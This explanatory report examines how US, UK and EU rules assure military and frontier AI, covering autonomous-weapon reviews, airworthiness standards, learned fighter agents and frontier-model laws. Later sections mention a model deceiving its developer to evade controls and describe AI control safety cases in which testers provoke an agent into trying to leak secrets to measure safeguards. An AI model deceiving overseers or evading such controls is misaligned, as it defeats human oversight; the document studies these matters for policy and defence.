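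The public also has no precedents to learn from. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 statement by a DoD spokesperson that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that this was still true shortly before the 2023 revision. DoD has since stopped answering the question, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DoD must report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, but developers elsewhere cannot see what evidence was enough for approval.

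### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles and ships, from sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

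The two defensive exemptions cover attacks on objects such as missiles and drones, not on people. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. None of the directive applies to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need." Human Rights Watch considers this a significant loophole, but the waiver covers only the approval process. The directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment remain in force. In practice, though, testers will have little time to examine a weapon that DoD needs urgently, and no senior reviewers would be there to object. A law for fiscal 2026 requires DoD to notify Congress of any waiver.

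### What NSPM-11 orders

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review of it every year. It also requires AI for national security to have four properties:

- **Reliable:** it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robust:** it maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions.
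- **Steerable:** people can shape its internal behavior toward a given set of objectives.
- **Controllable:** people can monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary.

The memorandum gives no thresholds for these properties either, but it orders defense and intelligence officials to submit standardized test methods to the White House within 120 days. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

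Requiring robustness, meaning that a weapon keeps working in untested conditions, may be difficult to reconcile with DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon to stop or request operator input if it cannot stay within its limits. A weapon that kept attacking in untested conditions would be more dangerous than one that stopped. DoD could resolve the conflict by counting a safe stop as acceptable performance.

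The 90 days ended on September 3, and three months later no updated directive is publicly known. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes DoD's plans for a new headquarters to unite its drone efforts, due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, but doesn't mention a new directive. DoD may have finished the update and kept it from the public, although it released the 2023 version. The law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, so members of Congress could know more than the public does.

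### A vendor's power over a fielded model

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, connect this clause to DoD's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. DoD, which wanted to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes, designated the company a supply-chain risk.

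According to Nguyen, the two sides were fighting over who would control the model after delivery and which uses of it are legal. The clause gives control to the government, but nobody has settled whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides the limits on use.

Assurance depends on whether the fielded model is still the one that DoD tested. Aviation uses configuration control to ensure this, but a company that runs a model on its own servers could update it overnight and make the test results out of date. A refusal that the company trained into the model before testing is a different problem, because testers can look for it. Requiring approval for every material change also has a drawback, because if a vendor discovers a dangerous fault, the government has to approve the correction quickly or keep using a model it knows is faulty.

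### The draft defense act

Congress may put parts of the directive into law through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on June 10. The draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement and specify criteria for verification and testing. It is also meant to clarify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic used to select targets.

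DoD would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be the most useful provision for assurance, because serious failures are too rare to learn much from on their own, and engineers can find the same fault from a near miss before anyone dies. Its value would depend on whether units notice and report the errors. If a drone destroys the wrong vehicle in an area that US forces never reach, the mistake may go unrecorded.

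The House committee's version would mostly require DoD to update its own policy and would give it more discretion. In June, NOTUS reported that the Senate bill had not reached the floor. The act was still under discussion on October 6, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Neither version is known to have become law as of December 5, 2026, and the final text may differ from both.

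### The people who would do the checking

The Senate draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work under realistic conditions. Liang reports that DoD's budget request for the coming year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, DoD requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was founded in late 2025 with $225 million. If Congress approved both requests, the test office would have to check far more on a much smaller budget.

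The offices for responsible AI are also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts in DoD's plan for putting its AI ethics principles into practice were incomplete as of April. The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. A working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, other work took priority.

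These gaps affect weapons directly because both senior reviews check whether a weapon's AI is consistent with this plan, and the directive's definition of robust AI comes from the plan. The GAO's count does not show how many of the unfinished efforts concern weapons, so it is a better measure of DoD's capacity for oversight than of any particular system's safety.

### Does targeting software count as a weapon?

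Software can now combine sensor data, propose targets and assign drones to attack them. The CSIS paper argues that any software able to select and engage targets without a human should count as an autonomous weapon, even if the drones it commands only follow instructions. Otherwise, DoD could review the drone thoroughly without reviewing the program that decides what it attacks.

The current definitions may already cover the clearest cases, in which a program selects a target and orders a drone to attack it without human approval. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the program does not count as one, and the program and drone together seem to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system. However, DoD could classify the program as a separate system that is not a weapon, which would put it outside the directive. A revised definition could settle whether the directive covers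 such programs.

When programs only recommend targets, a person still approves each attack, so the weapon is semi-autonomous at most and needs no senior review. But that approval may be a weak check if the person has little time or no independent information. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped US forces carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers can work in parallel. In his letter, Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by software recommendations as well as by autonomous weapons. CSIS's definition would not cover these programs as long as a human makes the final selection, so DoD would need a separate rule for testing them.

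### Too little restraint or too much?

Human Rights Watch argues that the directive restrains too little. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and officials can approve one that targets people. The group wants a ban on weapons that target people and on any weapon that operates without meaningful human control. It also objects that the 2023 revision weakened the wording. The 2012 version required procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures, while the new version requires "sufficient confidence." That change is less serious than it sounds, since no test program can guarantee the behavior of a complex weapon. The group also complains about secrecy, and this objection is stronger because outsiders cannot judge a standard as flexible as "appropriate" without seeing how officials apply it.

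CSIS cites the war in Ukraine to argue that DoD is too cautious. It contends that Russia is learning from every use of its autonomous drones and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. However, its paper is inconsistent about the evidence. It states that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. One of its recommendations is to experiment with autonomy in training and exercises. The directive already allows this because its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

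Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that DoD wrote it to accommodate new technology. He is not especially worried about another update, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. But the military has a stronger incentive to prevent failures that endanger US troops or waste ammunition than to prevent mistakes that harm civilians and go unreported.

There is little public evidence that the directive has blocked a useful weapon. The lack of known reviews before 2023 could mean that no military service wanted an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. It could also mean that the prospect of a review discouraged developers, or that they kept an operator in the loop to avoid one. The policy restrained developers only if one of the last two explanations is true, and DoD has not released records that could show which of the three is correct.

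## How do military safety and airworthiness standards treat learned components?

EASA currently allows learned components only up to Level C. US military standards set no such limit, because an official can accept whatever risk remains after engineers have reduced it as far as they can. The two main documents are MIL-STD-882E, which sets out how to grade hazards and the software that contributes to them, and MIL-HDBK-516C, which lists what to check before an aircraft flies.

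### Grading the hazard

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense (DoD) standard *System Safety* (2012), applies to a company when DoD writes it into a contract. Engineers list the hazards, grade each one by severity and probability, and reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. They should remove a hazard by design if they can. If they can't, they should turn first to protective devices, then to warnings, and last to procedures and training.

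Mishaps fall into four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. The marginal and negligible categories cover smaller injuries and losses. The military definition of "catastrophic" is broader than the one in civil aviation, which requires a failure that kills two or more people. Under the military definition, one death or a financial loss alone is enough, so losing a $20 million uncrewed jet is catastrophic even if nobody is hurt.

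Probability levels run from "frequent" to "improbable," which generally means less than one in a million. They describe the life of one item or a whole fleet, and each program must document the numbers it uses. The unit matters a lot, because a one-in-a-million chance of a mishap per flight hour becomes a 0.8 percent chance over the life of an aircraft that flies 8,000 hours.

A mishap's severity and probability together determine whether its risk level is High, Serious, Medium or Low. No combination is forbidden. A catastrophic mishap that is likely to happen often is a High risk, but an official with enough authority may still accept it. A representative of the system's users must agree to any High or Serious risk.

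### Grading the software

For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with a measure of control, because engineers cannot estimate a program's failure rate from historical data as they do for hardware. They assign each software function to one of five control categories and combine this with the severity of the hazard to get a software criticality index from 1 (most rigor required) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
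|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | controls hardware, with no chance for a person or system to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | controls hardware but leaves time for independent protections to act, or shows information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant protections against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
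| 4. Influential | informs an operator's decisions, but no action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

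When a neural network flies a fighter in mock combat against a crewed aircraft, one hazard is a midair collision, which is catastrophic. The network belongs in category 2 if a safety pilot or an automatic system has time to take over, and in category 1 if the aircraft pass too close for anyone to react. The index is 1 in both cases.

Adding a monitor and a backup therefore reduces the risk from this hazard, but not the rigor required of the network. ASTM's F3269, by contrast, relaxes design assurance for a function that trusted components keep within limits. Under MIL-STD-882E, the network would have to qualify for software control category 3 to reach even software criticality index 2, and category 3 requires something else to complete each of the network's commands. That is hardly possible when the network moves the stick many times a second. However, DoD components can approve a modified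 table, so a program could negotiate a different result.

The required analysis also works poorly for a network. The standard's definition of software includes data, so engineers must also assess the trained weights. They can read the code that multiplies and adds the weights, but they learn little from it about how the network behaves, as the faulty altitude network in the first section showed.

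A program that cannot complete the index 1 tasks can still proceed, but it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the High risk. This process is more flexible than civil practice and records the gap in the evidence, but it also allows an unexplained network to fly in a highly critical role once someone has signed to accept the risk.

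### A standard under revision

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E contains no method specific to machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that DoD issued Change 1 in September 2023 as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm, and that a technical group then identified 62 gaps in the standard. A joint working group that includes DoD's AI office was to recommend whether to revise the standard, replace it with an industry one, or combine the two. If the group chose revision, the Air Force would prepare an edition F in stages.

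No edition F of MIL-STD-882 is known to have appeared, and a safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on May 1 still refers to edition E. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defense purchasing, programs must assess hazards from AI and autonomy as part of system safety. This requirement does not specify a method.

### A service that certifies its own aircraft

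The US Army, Navy and Air Force each approve the designs of their own aircraft, which the FAA does not certify. All three use the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*. The handbook covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and is organized by engineering discipline, with chapters including structures, propulsion, flight control, and computer systems and software.

The handbook is guidance, so a program first selects and adapts the criteria that apply to its aircraft. The program and the service's airworthiness engineers agree on what evidence will satisfy each one. If the aircraft does not meet a criterion, the engineers assess the risk, typically with the MIL-STD-882E categories, and an official decides whether to accept that risk. The approval can carry restrictions, such as flying only over a test range.

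A civil applicant that doesn't meet a requirement normally has to change the design, show that it is equally safe in some other way, or obtain a formal exemption. Unlike the FAA, a military service has missions of its own that can justify extra risk, since grounding an aircraft can also lead to deaths. But the service that wants the aircraft also judges whether it is safe enough. The services reduce this conflict of interest by keeping their airworthiness engineers separate from the program office, though both answer to the same leadership.

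This arrangement makes it much easier to fly a learned component, because the service only has to decide that a particular aircraft is safe enough for a particular set of flights. It can do that without a general theory of how to certify neural networks. The handbook dates from December 2014, eight years before the first learned agents flew a US fighter, so it gives little guidance on the network itself.

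### Guidance on testing AI

DoD has published separate guidance on testing. DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A February 2025 guidebook covers developmental tests, which engineers run while building a system. Weapons must also meet the testing requirements of Directive 3000.09.

A program still needs a way to combine its evidence into one argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes one for DoD, but it is not DoD policy. Under the framework, the program writes down explicit claims about the system and attaches the evidence for each, from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. It prepares these claims during development, establishes them before fielding and maintains them in use. The result resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported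 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Learned agents in a real fighter

The best public example of military practice is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and an upgrade allows AI agents to control it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program.

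Engineers trained the ACE agents with reinforcement learning, over millions or even billions of simulated runs in which an agent moved the stick, rudder and throttle. DARPA's earlier AlphaDogfight Trials took place entirely in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how one team trained several policies for different parts of a dogfight and another policy to choose between them.

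The teams tested their agents in software simulation and then with the aircraft's hardware connected before a live flight. Search (2025) writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that learning the tools and training an agent could take years, although one team from the Air Force and MIT did it in six months. The F-16 is designed to be unstable, and its conventional flight control system keeps it flyable by turning a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The ACE agents had the same controls as a pilot, so they did not have to stabilize the aircraft themselves.

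In the first flights, from December 1 to 16, 2022, agents from ACE and an Air Force program flew 12 tests against simulated opponents, according to the 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Engineers could switch agents in minutes. They could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours, which an official credited to the aircraft's safety trip system. A civil regulator would treat each updated agent as a new version that needs its own approval.

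In 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. They sometimes revised flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The aircraft began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to head-on passes within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

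Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. According to The Debrief, the commandant of the Test Pilot School said the agents did not violate the training rules, which set safety limits for mock combat. A pilot can do little in the last second, so the protection depended on the safety pilots stepping in early if an agent broke those limits.

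The flights showed that a test team can fly learned agents in a dangerous setting without an accident if safety pilots and a trip system protect the aircraft. Kohler goes further and writes that they proved aerospace can use this kind of AI safely, but they do not show how often an agent would fail. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, 21 flights without a disconnection would establish only that the true disconnection rate is below about 13 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. The software changed throughout, so the evidence for any one version is weaker.

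The agents also had an easier job than a pilot in combat. Search points out that they did not need sensors to find their opponent, because the other aircraft transmitted its own position and movements. The agent therefore had fewer than 100 numbers to process, while real sensors can produce megabits of data every second, including false alarms and gaps. The opponents also cooperated.

### From test aircraft to uncrewed fighters

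The Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. The Air Force and the companies have publicized such milestones, but there is no known public hazard analysis, failure rate or airworthiness finding for the software that flies these aircraft. It is also unclear how much of that software is learned. An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot on board, which was one of the main protections that made the X-62A flights acceptable.

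Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A toward an airborne target. The target was a crewed T-38 jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. This later evidence partly answers Search's criticism, although the target was not trying to jam or deceive the sensor. Readers would also need to know how many intercepts the team attempted to calculate a success rate.

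Another test in April covered safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on the same aircraft in more detail. The system gradually blends commands from a backup maneuver into the pilot's as the safety margin shrinks, until the backup has full control, which avoids an abrupt switch. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

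A human pilot flew in all 14 scenarios. A learned agent may make different mistakes from a pilot who is trying to break the rules, so the flight results do not fully apply to learned agents. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that a related system kept a controller trained by reinforcement learning within its limits, but only on a simulated X-62A.

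### The British approach

The UK puts more weight on who is responsible. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to the ministry's AI projects, from weapons to personnel software. Each major defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have suitable assurance. When a system moves from a development team to an operational one, the receiving organization's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organization's executive board must also send one of the ministry's most senior officials an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

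Each use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. An organization can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a ministry-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the same senior official or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating assumes that the planned safeguards work as intended, so a dangerous project could be sent to a lower level of approval because its safeguards seem adequate in the plan. An independent reviewer should question whether those safeguards will work.

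JSP 936 deals with machine learning much more directly than MIL-STD-882E. It acknowledges that traceability often breaks down when engineers try to turn high-level requirements into low-level ones. In that case, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. Other duties resemble EASA's:

- Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data.
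- Tests must cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges, and show safe behavior outside it.
- After retraining, engineers must test old behavior as well as new, in case the network has lost an ability it had before.
- Users must monitor the system's performance and check that it is still operating in the conditions for which the ministry approved it.

The ministry sets no numerical limits and leaves the owner of each risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. As a baseline, it suggests that AI replacing a person or an older system should perform at least as well. For example, if a network plans routes that people used to plan, its risk of failure should be no greater than theirs. This test is practical when good records of human performance exist. JSP 936 also states that "AI must not be adopted" where the uncertainty in the assurance itself is too great, but it leaves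 officials to decide how much is too much. MIL-STD-882E has no equivalent rule.

The UK Ministry of Defence describes its AI directive, Part 1 of JSP 936, as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Its Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as a guide to the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers. The more detailed Part 2 of JSP 936 is not publicly available. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says the ministry has not yet turned the duty to monitor AI "at an appropriate rate" into concrete contract terms. Until it does, a supplier whose network passes acceptance tests could have no clear obligation to help if the network's performance later declines.

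## Which aviation and defense provisions could be applied to frontier models?

No authority certifies a frontier model before its developer releases it. But rules in three US states and the EU now require developers to do some of what aviation and defense authorities require of manufacturers. Lawmakers could extend these rules by borrowing five provisions: stricter requirements where a failure could cause more harm, independent review before release, configuration control, incident reporting with continuing oversight, and an explicit argument that the evidence supports a stated claim.

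### The rules in 2026

The three state laws use many of the same definitions. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

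All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

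In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to meet the requirement. Like a means of compliance in aviation, the code is optional, but following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has met the law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's requirements since August 2, 2026.

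| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations (AI Act) |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | no separate deadline |
| Required outside check | none | none | annual audit from 2028 | evaluation before release, with exceptions |
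| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover (AI Act) |

New York's fines were originally ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and 3 percent of its annual revenue is $300 million.

### Rigor graded by severity

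In aviation, the worst effect of a failure determines how much work developers must do. The state laws mainly use training compute and revenue to decide who must comply. Both are easy to measure but are poor measures of potential harm, since a small model trained on virology data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

The state laws also count a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under MIL-STD-882E, one death or $10 million in losses is enough to make a mishap catastrophic. The state laws also give developers wide discretion over how they manage these risks. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain what they do.

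The EU code is closer to the aviation approach. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. But each developer defines its own tiers, so two equally dangerous models could face different requirements.

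To borrow this provision fully, a regulator or standards body would have to publish a common scale and list the evidence needed at each level. For cyberattacks, the lowest level might require only automated tests. A higher level could add attempts by outside experts to misuse the model with its safeguards removed, and the highest could require proof that the safeguards withstand skilled attackers. Like software levels in aviation, these levels would not correspond to measured failure rates.

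A common scale would save work on less capable models. The main drawback would be the time needed to agree on it, and a badly placed boundary could be hard to move once companies had planned their products around it.

### Independent review before release

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from a public authority, and an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials who did not develop it. The developer of a frontier model, however, makes the final decision to release it. The UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested some models before release since 2024, but only with the developers' agreement.

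Under the EU code, qualified outside evaluators must normally test a model before release. They need enough access to do this, which can include a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The code suggests that 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if a genuine search finds no qualified evaluator. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report. The office does not have to approve the model before release.

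Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's annual audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report material deviations from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

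The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, and not whether a model is safe enough to release. A company with a weak framework could follow it and pass. An aviation-style review would need an outside body with the power to block a release, at least for models in the highest risk tier.

The direct cost would be small for a large developer. If five evaluators worked on each of the code's four risks for 20 days, the work would take 400 person-days and cost $800,000 at $2,000 a day, plus computing. The delay would matter more, because a company that released four models a year would spend 80 working days, about a third of the year, on outside evaluations unless it could overlap them with other work.

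### Configuration control

Aviation authorities approve an exact version of a design. Under FAA rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Any other change is major and needs closer scrutiny.

A developer can change a frontier model's weights, standing instructions, tools or filters without changing its product name. The EU code covers many such changes. It requires developers to update their risk report if further training, new tools or more computing per answer materially change what the model can do. If they make the change deliberately, they must finish reassessing the risks before releasing it. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In the three states, by contrast, each large developer sets its own criteria for when a model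 is "substantially modified."

A regulator could require developers to record every released configuration and give it an identifier that outside evaluators can check. Customers would then know whether test results still applied to the model they were using. The US government already wants advance approval of material changes to AI systems that its forces depend on. Keeping records would take little extra work, since software companies already track versions, but reassessing changed models could delay useful updates.

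Urgent fixes would need a faster process. If a developer finds that a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards, leaving the fault in place for 20 business days could be worse than releasing a lightly tested correction. The developer could instead disable the affected function at once, then complete the full assessment before restoring it.

### Incident reporting and continuing oversight

The FAA credits aviation's safety record partly to managing risks while aircraft are in service. US manufacturers must report certain failures and defects within 24 hours of determining that they occurred, even if nobody was hurt. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or ground aircraft.

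New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours, which is reasonably close to aviation practice, but they cover far fewer events than aviation rules do. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury or meets another part of the definition. The definition focuses on actual harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

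The EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Developers may have to reassess a model after a near miss, but they do not have to file a separate incident report.

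Near-miss reporting is the most valuable provision to add. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and the FAA generally does not penalize people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar system could let one AI developer learn from another's failed safeguard before anyone exploited the same weakness. New York and Illinois plan to publish anonymized summaries of incidents, but only once a year, starting in 2028 and 2029.

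Filing these reports would cost little compared with detecting the incidents. Developers would need to monitor use closely, which could intrude on customers' privacy. They might also investigate less if every discovery exposed them to a lawsuit. Legal protection for near-miss reports would reduce the fear of lawsuits, but it should not cover incidents that caused harm.

Someone must also have the power to act on reports. New York will charge large developers for its oversight office and bar them from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the law gives the office no power to withdraw a model because it is unsafe. The EU's AI Office has more authority because the AI Act lets it require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

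### An explicit argument for safety

A safety case spells out its reasoning, much of which DO-178C leaves unstated. The UK uses safety cases for military aircraft and has required them from offshore platform operators since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to frontier models in *Safety Cases*. They described four kinds of argument a developer could make:

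- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- controls would stop it from causing one
- it would behave well even though it could cause one
- other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe

The UK institute has since helped turn such arguments into templates. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out an argument that a model cannot substantially help cyberattackers. The developer lists the ways it might help, chooses a test task to represent each one, and shows that the model fails these tasks even when experts try to get the best performance from it. The main weakness is the assumption that the tasks represent real attacks.

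*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) addresses controls, using the example of an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak secrets. Testers make the agent attempt this, and the company measures how reliably its safeguards stop the attempts. This test is much like feeding dangerous commands to an aircraft's runtime monitor, and it has the same limitation, because the provoked attempts may not resemble what the agent would really do.

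These papers use hypothetical systems, but Anthropic applied the approach to a real one in October 2025. In a pilot report, it concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic had released the model five months earlier, so the report was not a condition of release. The company published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before the external release of a model that reaches certain capability levels. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group reviews separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

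The EU code requires something close to a safety case. Developers must justify to the AI Office in detail why the risks are acceptable, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The state laws require only summaries of risk assessments. Lawmakers could require the full argument and have an independent reviewer try to refute it before release. This would take senior engineers' time, which is probably in short supply, and some details would have to stay confidential.

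A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft killed all 14 people aboard. An official review (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

### Treating a new version as a major change

A written argument makes it easier to see which evidence a change has invalidated. Suppose a developer has fully assessed version 4 of a model and wants to release version 4.1, which is version 4 trained further on long programming tasks. Version 4.1 can also run commands on a computer and use four times as much computation per answer.

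Under a rule like the FAA's, this would be a major change because it clearly affects how the model operates. The EU code would also require a reassessment before release if the changes were material, as they almost certainly are here. But the developer would not have to repeat work that was still valid.

| Evidence from version 4 | What to do for version 4.1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the original training data | reuse, and add the new data | the original training has not changed |
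| Protection of the weights | reuse after review | storage is the same, but a more capable model may attract stronger attackers |
| List of risk scenarios | extend | the model can now act on a computer |
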